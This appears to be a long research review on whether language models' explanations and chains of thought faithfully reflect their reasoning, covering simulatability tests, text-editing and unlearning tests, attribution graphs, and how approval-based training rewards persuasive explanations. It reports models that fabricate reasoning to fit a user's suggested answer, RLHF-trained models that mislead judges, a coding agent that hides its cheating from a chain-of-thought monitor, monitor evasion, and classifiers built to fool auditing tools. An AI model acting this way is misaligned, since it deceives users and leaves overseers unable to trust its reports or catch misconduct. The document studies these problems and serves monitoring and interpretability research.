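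This problem would make NSG too low. A predictor that ignores explanations is equally accurate with and without them, so its NSG is zero.

Poché and colleagues also tried hiding the category names, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class 0", so that the predictor couldn't just recognise a surgeon's biography. But the best-scoring explanation in that version only revealed that Class 0 meant surgeon, and contained no information about how the system made its decisions. They recommend including an empty explanation like this in every such test, to see whether the real ones score higher.

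People may use explanations differently than language models do. Hong and Roth tested both human users and models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), and Mayne and colleagues describe that paper's findings as positive.

### Which questions count?

A tester can also raise or lower the score by choosing new questions that are closer to the original or further from it. The NSG fell when Mayne and colleagues allowed larger differences between the two descriptions. They expected this, since an explanation of one case should be most useful for similar cases.

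*What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe*, by Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, calls an explanation sufficient if it determines the output across all the inputs it could apply to. The paper proves that if a model's output can vary among inputs with the same explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who earns under €20,000 unless they own a home, and explains a refusal by the low income. That explanation correctly predicts refusal for every tenant who earns under €20,000, but it fails for homeowners with the same income because the lender's rule exempts them.

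In their own test, the model under study writes new inputs that it considers consistent with its explanation. This should favour the model, but the explanations were still insufficient, and larger or more capable models did no better. This is compatible with Mayne and colleagues' results, because an explanation can improve predictions without being enough to determine the answer, and an NSG of about 35% means that most of the predictors' errors remain.

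### Beyond yes-or-no questions

All the main NSG results come from questions with two possible answers, mostly about short lists of facts. The explanations can cover much of what the model was given, and the answer can change in only a few ways. Mayne and colleagues also tried a set of written questions about social stereotypes, where the NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. They regard extending the work to free-form text as an open problem.

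The most important contrary evidence comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who used an AI investigator to find strange responses to real users' prompts. The investigator edited each prompt and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit. In one case, a Qwen model had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and in its reasoning trace, it gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The model's explanation left out the show's position, much as the shoppers praised the quality of identical stockings without mentioning where they were placed.

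Karvonen and colleagues then asked two models, answering without a reasoning trace, to explain behaviour of this kind. Five predictors, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether particular edits would change the behaviour. They did no better with the explanations than with the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Mayne's because the tasks differ. A model asked about heart disease can name factors that doctors usually consider, and it probably uses many of them. A strange response may depend on an odd detail that nobody would guess from a textbook. If so, self-explanations are least informative about surprising behaviour, which is the behaviour people most want explained.

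### Rare failures and safety

A good average score can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose that in 10,000 predictions, explanations raise the number correct from 7,000 to 7,800, for an NSG of 27%. If the model then starts to rely on an improper factor without mentioning it, and this makes 50 of the correct predictions wrong, the NSG falls only to 25%. The published scores have a margin of error of about two points either way, so a tester could easily miss the change, even though 50 people might have been refused a loan for a hidden reason.

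Averages across datasets also hide failures. The mean NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the self-driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so predictors would have done better without its explanations. Mayne and colleagues accept that NSG measures the average case and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They also leave open whether a model that explains itself well in ordinary tasks would still do so when it had an incentive to mislead, and they call for versions of the test that use AI safety questions.

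Karvonen and colleagues' investigations included some behaviour that concerns safety researchers. In one, a model helped an employee secretly get around safety review and legal oversight. The investigator traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold" by editing the prompt, without relying on the model's explanation. Anyone with access to a model can do the same for roughly $1 to $2 per investigation, so an explanation adds little when an experiment can settle the question.

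Explanations would be more valuable where no such experiment is possible. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test, even though it never wrote that down. The suspicion isn't a sentence in the prompt that she can delete to see whether the behaviour changes. Karvonen and colleagues argue that tests with known answers are still worth running, because a method that fails them is unlikely to be trustworthy in the harder cases.

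## Testing the reasoning text and the model's internals

In hint tests and prediction tests, researchers change the question and observe the answer. Neither test can show whether the reasoning text affected the answer, or what the model was computing while it wrote. To find out, researchers keep the question the same and change the text or the model. This requires far more access than a doctor or a loan applicant has. Researchers must be able to read a chain of thought and give the model an edited version, and they need the model's files to change its internals. Most of the results therefore come from small open models, or from companies studying their own models.

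### Editing the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited chains of thought in four ways that later studies still use.

| Test | What researchers change | What counts as faithful | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | They cut the text off partway and ask for the answer | The answer changes | Whether the missing steps described the model's reasoning |
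| Inserted mistake | They put an error into one step and let the model write the rest | The answer changes | Whether a model that kept its answer ignored the text or noticed the error |
| Filler | They replace the text with dots | The answer changes | Whether the model missed the text or the dots confused it |
| Paraphrase | They reword the beginning and let the model write the rest | The answer stays the same | Whether the steps, however worded, are the ones the model followed |

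In one of their examples, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24 to 20 in its reasoning text and let it continue. It reached 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%. The model had found the right answer before the edit, so it must have been following the edited text when it changed its answer.

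Lanham and colleagues mostly tested a now-obsolete model with 175 billion parameters. How much the model relied on its reasoning text depended on the task. Writing the text changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, most of which it could answer without writing anything. On seven of the eight tasks, the text changed this model's answer less often than that of a smaller model with 13 billion parameters.

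Adding dots in place of reasoning did not improve the model's accuracy, and paraphrasing the reasoning barely lowered it. Lanham and colleagues took this as evidence that the model was neither using the extra tokens for hidden computation nor hiding information in its choice of words. This may not hold for current models, since GPT-6 Astra can describe an everyday scene in its reasoning and still answer correctly.

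### If 90 of 100 answers survive

Suppose researchers delete a model's reasoning text on 100 questions and 90 of the answers stay the same. The model did not need the text for those 90 answers, but that doesn't make the text false. Similarly, a woman may answer 15% of 80 in her head, then write that 10% is 8 and 5% is 4, which makes 12. If someone tears up the paper, she will still say 12. Her notes may describe what she did, or she may have remembered the answer and made up the steps, and tearing up the paper doesn't reveal which. Lanham and colleagues think reasoning can be unfaithful in more ways if the model writes it after settling on a conclusion, but they don't treat such reasoning as unfaithful by definition.

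Some of the ten answers that changed may have done so by chance, as in a hint test. Others may have changed because a row of dots in place of reasoning is unusual input for the model. Even if the model did need the text to produce its answers, the text may not explain them, like the chain of thought that consisted only of "It's 30".

Researchers can learn more from the same test by recording probabilities instead of only the final answer. *LIFT* (2025) measures how far the logarithm of the answer's probability falls when a step and everything after it are removed. If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% after the full text and 45% after only the first two steps, the drop is ln(0.90) − ln(0.45) = ln 2, or about 0.69. Recording only the answer might show no change, since 45% could still be the highest probability among four options. *LIFT* uses truncation as an independent check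 on its other measurements because cutting steps avoids the strange sentences that insertions sometimes create.

An answer can agree with the steps before it even if the model didn't use those steps to reach it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) studies tasks in which the model first writes an intermediate result, and a fixed rule determines which decision should follow. For example, the model might fill in a medical checklist, with the rule that a patient needs a referral if at least three boxes are ticked. A model that ticks two boxes and decides against a referral is consistent with its checklist, but it may have decided from the patient's description and filled in the boxes to match. So the researchers change the intermediate result and ask for the decision again. If the model still decides against a referral when the checklist shows four ticks, it wasn't using the checklist. *Breaking the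 Chain* counts a model as strongly faithful only if its decision follows from the intermediate result both before and after the change.

### Making a model unlearn a step

If researchers delete the sentence "metal conducts heat" from a model's reasoning text, the model can still use that fact, which it learned in training. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore removed the knowledge from the model itself.

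The researchers had four small models answer multiple-choice questions with a chain of thought, then split each chain into sentences. For each sentence, they adjusted the model's parameters until it was less likely to produce the sentence's content words, while keeping its other output close to the original. They then asked the question again without letting the model write any reasoning. They counted the chain of thought as faithful if unlearning at least one of its sentences changed the answer.

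By this standard, between 22% and 71% of the texts were faithful, depending on the model and the dataset. Tutek and colleagues also ran the mistake-insertion test on the same texts, and unlearning changed the answer more often than inserting mistakes did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

These figures cover only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a chain of thought, like the 90 in the example above. In a substantial share of them, a sentence in the chain of thought still contained information that the model apparently needed to reach its answer, even though it could give the same answer without writing that sentence.

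Unlearning can also change a model's behavior in unrelated ways, so the researchers tested for this. The models' accuracy on a broad set of exam questions fell by at most 0.3 percentage points, and their answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset stayed the same about 95% to 99% of the time. Accidental changes were therefore rare for any one sentence, but a typical text had about five sentences, and it counted as faithful if unlearning any one of them changed the answer. If unlearning a sentence changes an unrelated answer 3% of the time, five sentences would produce at least one accidental change in 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, of cases. Accidental changes at that rate couldn't account for most of the results, but they could inflate them.

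The standard is also easy to meet because the text may include a sentence that states the answer. In one of Tutek and colleagues' examples, making the model unlearn such a sentence lowered the answer's probability, which is unsurprising and doesn't show how the model had reached the answer.

If no answer changes, the text may still be faithful, because the unlearning may have failed or the model may have had another way to reach the same answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness, but the bound holds only if the changes they saw were not accidents.

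They also asked people to rate how well 100 of the steps supported the model's answer. The ratings barely correlated with how much unlearning each step lowered the answer's probability (0.15, where 1 would be perfect agreement). A reader looking for the step that mattered most will therefore often pick the wrong one.

### How much of a cue's effect passes through the text

When a professor's opinion changes a model's answer, it may do so by changing what the model writes, or it may affect the answer directly and leave the text as decoration. Mediation analysis, a method from statistics, separates the two routes. Zaman and Srivastava used it on chains of thought that never mentioned the cue. They collected one text that the model had written without the cue and one that it had written with it, then combined each text with each version of the question. With invented numbers, the probability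 of the cued answer might look like this:

| | Text written without the cue | Text written with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the cue | 10% | 50% |
| Question with the cue | 35% | 80% |

Adding the cue to the question but keeping the old text raises the probability from 10% to 35%, so the direct effect is 25 percentage points. Removing the cue from the question but keeping the text it led to gives 50%, so the indirect effect, which passes through the text, is 40 points. In symbols, with x and c for the original question and text, x_h and c_h for the versions with the cue, and p for the probability of the cued answer,

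direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c),

both averaged over many questions. The two need not add up to the total, which is 70 points here, because the cue and the text can reinforce each other.

The professor's opinion had an indirect effect clearly above zero in all three small models on every task. A data tag that listed the answer worked mostly by the direct route, which makes sense because a model can copy an answer from a tag without any reasoning. Black squares beside the answer worked mostly through the text. In one larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the text written in response to the tag lowered the probability of the tagged answer.

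An indirect effect shows only that the text is causally faithful, which is an easy standard to meet. Text that ends with "so the answer is A" will push the model towards A when researchers attach it to another version of the question, even if everything before that sentence is invented.

### Tracing an answer through the model

Anthropic's attribution graphs trace how a model computes its answer to a single prompt. To make each graph, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) ran the prompt through their approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku and recorded which of the copy's recognisable components, called features, were active at each token. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token, then discarded the weak links and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

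When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph linked Dallas to features for Texas, and linked those and features for capitals to Austin. It also linked Dallas directly to Austin. Because the graph describes the copy, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it by replacing the Texas features in the original model with California ones, and the model answered Sacramento.

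They used the same method to check whether the model's written calculations matched its internal ones. The two matched in one case, where the model needed the square root of 0.64 and the graph showed it working from the square root of 64.

In another case, they asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and the user in the prompt claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The graph showed that the model had instead worked backwards from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, since 5 × 0.8 is exactly 4. Suppressing the features along this route disrupted the result, and when the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's "cosine" changed to fit. The cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

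This text could easily have passed a truncation test, because the final answer may well have depended on the written 0.8. A hint test would have shown that the acknowledgement was missing, but not where the 0.8 came from.

When the user suggested no answer, the model still wrote down a value for the cosine. Lindsey and colleagues saw no sign of a real calculation in the graph, but they couldn't rule out one that their tools had missed. Every graph contains errors, where the copy fails to match the original. The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they show what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to that word. Because the method fails on most prompts, it is better at showing that a model *can* work backwards than at measuring how often it does.

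### Putting internal states into words

Other methods translate a model's internal state into words. The simplest is the logit lens, which converts the state partway through the computation into tokens as if it were the final state. Zaman and Srivastava applied it to reasoning texts that contained neither "Stanford" nor "professor", although the question had included a cue citing a Stanford professor. Words from the cue still often appeared in the lens's output, near the word "answer", at turning points such as "however", and at the numbers that introduced each step.

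A word that appears this way may have no effect on the answer, since the model could be representing the professor only because the question mentions the professor. Zaman and Srivastava therefore used mediation analysis to show that the cue influenced the answer, and the logit lens only to see where traces of the cue appeared.

Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's internal state as input and answer questions about it in plain sentences. These answers are much richer than a list of tokens, but they are also new explanations that might be fluent and wrong. To check them, the researchers examined models that had learned particular information in extra training, and asked about that information when it appeared nowhere in the prompt. The trained models could recover some of it, so they weren't just paraphrasing the prompt. In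 these tests, the researchers could compare the answers with information they knew had been planted. An auditor would not have that comparison if such a system reported that the model being examined suspected it was being tested, and would need other evidence before believing the report.

### Tools that ignore the model

A tool that examines a model's internals can produce a convincing picture that has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this with image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for the classification. The researchers replaced the classifier's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. A map that explains what the classifier has learned should change drastically when those parameters are randomized.

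Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several layers, but the areas marked as counting for or against the classification no longer matched those in the original map. Someone judging by eye could have taken the new map for a sensible explanation.

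Adebayo and colleagues also trained classifiers on shuffled labels, which the classifiers had to memorise, leaving them only able to guess on new pictures. Some of the maps still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. If the pictures had been CT scans and the labels diagnoses, a doctor might have seen a neatly outlined organ even though the system had learned nothing about disease.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the test depends on the images. It used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network clearly differed from its maps for a random one. A picture of a single bird is a hard test for any method, since there is little else to highlight. The original failure therefore doesn't prove that Guided Backpropagation is useless,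 but it shows that a plausible map is no evidence that the method works.

The same problem has appeared in language models. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) extracted features from models with random parameters and found that the features' automated interpretability ratings were similar to those for trained models. Readable labels are therefore weak evidence that a tool has found something the model uses. Experiments like the one that switched the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento are much better evidence, because they change the model's behaviour in a way the researchers predicted.

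### How often the tests disagree

Two tests can rank two models' explanations in opposite orders. Tutek and colleagues tested models on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps. In the unlearning test, 31% of LLaMA-3-8B's texts looked faithful, compared with 22% of Phi-3's. The mistake-insertion test gave 32% for LLaMA-3-8B and 50% for Phi-3. Even a single test can give different results depending on how it is scored. Young reports that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 hint-test cases produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

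The tests are likely to disagree somewhat because they reward different behavior. A model that changes its answer whenever researchers edit its reasoning text will do well when they insert mistakes but badly when they paraphrase. To do well on both tests, a model has to respond to the meaning of the text and ignore the wording.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, studied the disagreement by training three small models to score better on one test and checking whether their scores on the others improved too. When they trained on one of the four text edits, scores on the other three improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another. If the tests had nothing in common, we would expect improvement in about half of the comparisons. Training on the unlearning test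 carried over more reliably. Scores on the tests that edit or analyse the text improved in 24 of 30 comparisons and 23 of 25.

However, training on the filler test raised the unlearning score by only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 83% of the gain from training on unlearning itself. So a developer who reports that training made a model "more faithful" may have improved its score on one test by a few hundredths and changed little else.

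### Testing the tests

To judge tests that disagree, researchers need cases where they already know which explanation is faithful. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposed measuring a test's diagnosticity, the probability that it gives the more faithful of two explanations the higher score. A test that assigned scores at random would have a diagnosticity of 0.5.

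Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created test cases by editing what a model believes. For example, they might edit one copy of a model to believe that Berlin is the capital of France, and another to believe that London is. Both copies should say no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" would then be faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second, and a good test should detect that difference.

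None of the seven tests beat guessing on every task with both models. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, but it was significantly better than guessing in only five of eight measurements. On simple factual questions like the one about Paris, the filler test scored 0.82 with a Qwen model but 0.28 with a Gemma model, where it usually ranked the wrong explanation higher. Larger Qwen models, with up to 72 billion parameters, did not produce consistently better results.

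Two of the tests scored almost zero, but they are probably better than those scores suggest. One inserts a random word into the question and checks whether the explanation mentions it, much like a hint test. The other is a simple version of simulatability. Both give yes-or-no scores, so the two explanations probably tied most of the time, and the benchmark counts a tie as a failure. The truncation test's score on the factual questions rose from 0.03 to 0.75 when Zaman and Srivastava measured changes in probability instead of changes in the answer, which is a good reason to record probabilities in any of these tests, as *LIFT* does.

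The benchmark also depends on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. It nearly always did on the factual questions, but less than half the time on a task about analogies, so a low score on that task may be due to a failed edit rather than a flaw in the test. In the main experiments, they made the edits by putting the false fact in the prompt. The explanations were written to fit the edits instead of coming from the model, because the models' own explanations often left out the altered fact.

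The benchmark can therefore show that a test is unreliable, most convincingly on the factual questions, where the edits clearly worked. A high score is weaker evidence that a test is reliable, because the benchmark's faithful and unfaithful explanations differ in the facts they cite. The explanation that the heart patient's doctor received cited only true facts but left out the patient's age, and a test could score perfectly on the Berlin and London examples and still miss that kind of omission.

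## How demanding explanations can reward convincing ones

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires access to the system, and usually running it many times. A patient or a loan applicant gets one piece of text and can only read it. If companies work to satisfy such readers, demanding more explanations may make them more convincing without making them more faithful.

Researchers often measured the quality of explanations by how people responded to them. Bernease Herman, a data scientist, gave an early warning about this practice in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017). Herman distinguished descriptive explanations from persuasive ones, and argued that optimising for people's responses could build their preferences and biases into the explanations at the expense of transparency.

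The argument can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who demand explanations mostly judge them by how they read.
2. Developers and suppliers favour systems whose explanations people judge well.
3. An explanation can read well without being faithful.

Therefore, the demand for explanations makes them more persuasive without making them more faithful.

Nobody has to intend to deceive anyone for this to happen.

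### Do people judge only the text?

Readers seem to have little to judge an explanation by except how convincing it is. In Palod and colleagues' exam experiment, people were most likely to say they understood how the AI had reached its answer when they read an explanation that a different model had written afterwards. People who rate a chat model's replies during training are in a similar position, because they see the replies but not how the model produced them.

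Some people who ask for explanations can also test them. A regulator with access to a credit-scoring system can change an applicant's district and run it again, and a mathematician can check a proof in Lean. A system gains little by giving such people a convincing but false explanation, which may even help them find the fault. Demands for explanations therefore reward persuasiveness when they come from most customers and raters, but much less when they come from an authority that tests the system itself.

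### How approval can rise while accuracy stays the same

The effect is easiest to see with answers, which are either right or wrong. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, half of them right, and judges accept 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. They accept 40 + 15 = 55 answers. Training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, so judges accept 60% of them. The total accepted rises to 40 + 30 = 70, although still only half of the answers are right.

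Another system might reach the same approval rate by becoming more accurate. If judges still accepted 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, it would have to get 80 of the 100 right for judges to accept 70 answers (64 right and 6 wrong).

| | Answers that are right | Wrong answers accepted | Approval | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 55% | 73% |
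| After training that makes wrong answers convincing | 50% | 60% | 70% | 57% |
| After training that makes answers accurate | 80% | 30% | 70% | 91% |

A developer who looks only at approval can't tell the two trained systems apart. A training process that rewards only approval doesn't distinguish them either, so it will favour whichever improvement is easier to learn. On problems the system can't yet solve, that may well be better presentation.

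The incentive to answer correctly also shrinks as wrong answers become more convincing. Before training, replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises the chance of approval from 30% to 80%. Once judges accept 60% of wrong answers, the same correction raises it by only 20 percentage points instead of 50.

Explanations can become less faithful even if every decision stays the same. Suppose a lender's AI system refuses 100 applicants, 80 because of their income and 20 because of the district they live in. Reviewers approve 90% of the explanations that cite income but only 50% of those that cite district, because refusing someone over their district sounds unfair. If every explanation is faithful, reviewers approve 72 + 10 = 82 of them. If the system cites income every time, they approve 90, but 20 of the 100 explanations are false.

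### Language models that learned to mislead people

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the argument about answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used a standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback to train two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to solve programming problems. People then had between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared these judgments with the known solutions.

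After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but people approved more of their answers. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points for questions about passages and 18.3 for programs. The model that answered questions had learned to invent evidence or use it selectively, and to argue consistently for false conclusions. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read and more often passed the tests that participants wrote.

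The result is more worrying because the researchers hadn't set out to train models that mislead. But the models are now obsolete, and people with more time might have caught more mistakes. The rewards during training also came from automated substitutes for human judgement rather than from the participants, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer keeps collecting fresh ratings from careful experts.

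In 2026, Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Gemini model, whose rewards from an AI judge rose while its accuracy fell. This makes it less likely that the effect was peculiar to two small models from 2024, although it isn't a replication with people.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey of more than 250 papers, gives a reason to expect this. A reward model learns from a limited set of rated texts. As training changes the language model, its texts become less like the rated ones, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. The reward model can therefore become less reliable just as the language model is learning which texts score highly.

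Developers can avoid part of the problem by rewarding only answers that a program can check. A wrong answer to an arithmetic problem then gets no reward, however well the model defends it. But this reward doesn't depend on the explanation, so it doesn't directly encourage faithful ones. When Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model this way, it mentioned planted cues more often at first, then stopped improving.

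### Does approval make explanations less faithful?

Fewer experiments directly address unfaithful explanations than wrong answers that look right. In *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025), Pedro Ferreira, Wilker Aziz and Ivan Titov showed that training on preferences can make a model's explanations less faithful, because the reward model receives the explanation but cannot compare it with what produced the answer. A model can then score well by using a forbidden shortcut and writing an explanation that leaves it out. When the researchers also gave the reward model information about which parts of the input had influenced the answer, the trained models produced fewer misleading explanations.

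Those were controlled settings, designed so that the approved explanation and the faithful one would differ. In many ordinary cases the two will be the same. If a model flags a patient because of chest pain, a cardiologist will approve of an explanation that cites chest pain. Teague McMillan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback can even improve faithfulness in some settings. The selection argument therefore doesn't rule out gains in faithfulness, but it does show that nothing in the reward protects faithfulness when a false explanation would be more welcome than a true one.

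### The two reporters

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, explains why better ratings alone might not fix this. In their thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch the vault through a camera. The system is very good at predicting what will happen there, so its internal state contains information about where the diamond is. People can't read that state, so they train a "reporter", an additional component that takes the state as input and answers their questions in plain language.

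Training could produce either of two reporters. One translates the internal state, so it answers that the diamond is gone whenever the state represents it as gone. The other uses the same information to predict what a person watching the camera would believe, and gives that answer. The two answers differ when the state represents the diamond as gone but a thief has tampered with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there.

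| What happened | What the camera shows | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator of human belief: is it there? | What people would mark as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in plain view | An empty stand | No | No | No |
| Theft with a faked picture | The diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

If the people training the reporter use only cases where they are sure what happened, both reporters answer every question correctly, and the scores don't show which one the training has produced. If a case with a faked picture gets into the training data, the simulator scores higher, because people mark the wrong answer as correct. More ratings of the same kind don't help, since the simulator is designed to agree with the raters.

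If a model flagged a patient because of her age, a faithful explanation would cite her age, while a merely persuasive one would cite whatever a cardiologist would find reasonable. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the second kind of explanation when it said it had added two numbers by carrying the one, though it had used a different method.

The thought experiment doesn't show that real training produces the simulator. A translator might be easier to learn, since it doesn't have to model human beliefs in addition to the vault. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways of favouring the translator, such as penalising complicated reporters, and for each one they described a possible situation in which it would fail. Their standard was very demanding, because they wanted a method that works even in the worst case. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles suggest that trained reporters can do some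 real translation, at least of information that researchers have planted.

### Innocent explanations for biased classifiers

A supplier that benefits from a biased system has a more direct reason to want a misleading explanation. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues used data on income and reoffending to show that such explanations can exist. They took classifiers that treated groups unequally and found simple sets of rules that matched most of their decisions but looked considerably fairer. An auditor who judged the system by those rules would think it fairer than it was.

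Dylan Slack and colleagues showed something similar for feature-attribution tools in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built classifiers that discriminated by race or gender, yet the tools often attributed the classifiers' decisions to harmless features. The technique worked better against LIME than against SHAP. The tools worked as designed, but the classifiers behaved differently when the tools tested them than in normal use.

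Both studies used small classifiers on tables of data. They showed what a dishonest supplier could do, but didn't measure how many suppliers do it. A company that did it on purpose would risk fines and public embarrassment if a regulator or former employee exposed it.

Misleading explanations can spread without any such plan. Suppose a bank tries two explanation tools. One sometimes tells applicants that their district counted against them, and the other never does. The second attracts fewer complaints, so the bank keeps it. The managers might sincerely believe they chose the clearer tool. A language model may produce misleading explanations without a separate tool. Afolabi and colleagues found medical models presenting an answer copied from a hint as the product of clinical reasoning.

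Unlike the applicant, an auditor has a good defence against all of this if she can vary the suspected factor in the system customers actually use, without relying on anything the supplier says.

### Grading the reasoning by accident

A model's chain of thought may reveal more than its final answer because developers try not to reward the reasoning for reading well. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that the chain of thought may contain things that training discourages in the output, such as an intention to misbehave. It loses this advantage if anyone trains it to look good.

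In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a coding agent when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. After too much of this training, the agent still cheated at a significant rate, but its chain of thought hid its intention to do so. Someone relying on the monitor's reports could have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally given graders access to the chains of thought of several recent models during training. A grader is a language model that scores attempts at a task, and its score feeds into the reward. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI discovered the mistake when it built an automatic detector and scanned past training runs. Anthropic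 had made the same kind of mistake, exposing chains of thought in 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, this was at least the company's second independent incident.

OpenAI concluded that the accident probably hadn't made its models much harder to monitor, for two reasons. Seeing the chain of thought made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores. OpenAI's measure of monitorability also stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that this measure was unaffected, but did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

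Redwood Research mostly agreed, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have added. But the evidence can't rule out a small effect on something rare. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score only for those. They would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million (the review gives ten times this, apparently because of an arithmetic error). Over a very large training run, that could be enough for the model to stop mentioning the goal, while its chain of thought on everything else stayed the same and the monitorability score might not change.

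The comparison of graders has a similar weakness. Graders that saw the chain of thought agreed with those that didn't about as often as graders with slightly different instructions agreed with each other. If different instructions change 3% of scores, as Redwood Research thinks plausible, a 1% effect from seeing the chain of thought could go unnoticed.

OpenAI also reported several experiments in which it rewarded models for particular features of their chains of thought, such as sounding more confident. The training was too little to change those features, although all but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model. This is reassuring about the features OpenAI tested, but rare admissions of bad intentions might respond differently. Redwood Research put the chance that the accident had suppressed something of that kind at perhaps 3%.

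OpenAI set out guidelines for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under these guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from graders removes the direct reward for reasoning that looks good.

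Training can still put some pressure on the chain of thought indirectly. Training a model to write acceptable answers can change how it writes its reasoning, and developers sometimes train new models on text from older models that may already have the problem. Redwood Research thinks either effect could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

The evidence on whether ordinary training has this effect is mixed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning at the scales then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, is less likely to include incriminating information in it, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instruct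 it to. The overview doesn't explain the decline, which could come from greater ability rather than from any reward for looking innocent. It also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

Hiding the chain of thought from graders mainly helps the people who monitor a model. Customers normally see a summary or a separate explanation instead, and companies have a strong incentive to make that text pleasing to read.

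### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

Developers can also change what they reward. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model's chain of thought if it helped a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. This turns the idea behind Normalized Simulatability Gain into a training target.

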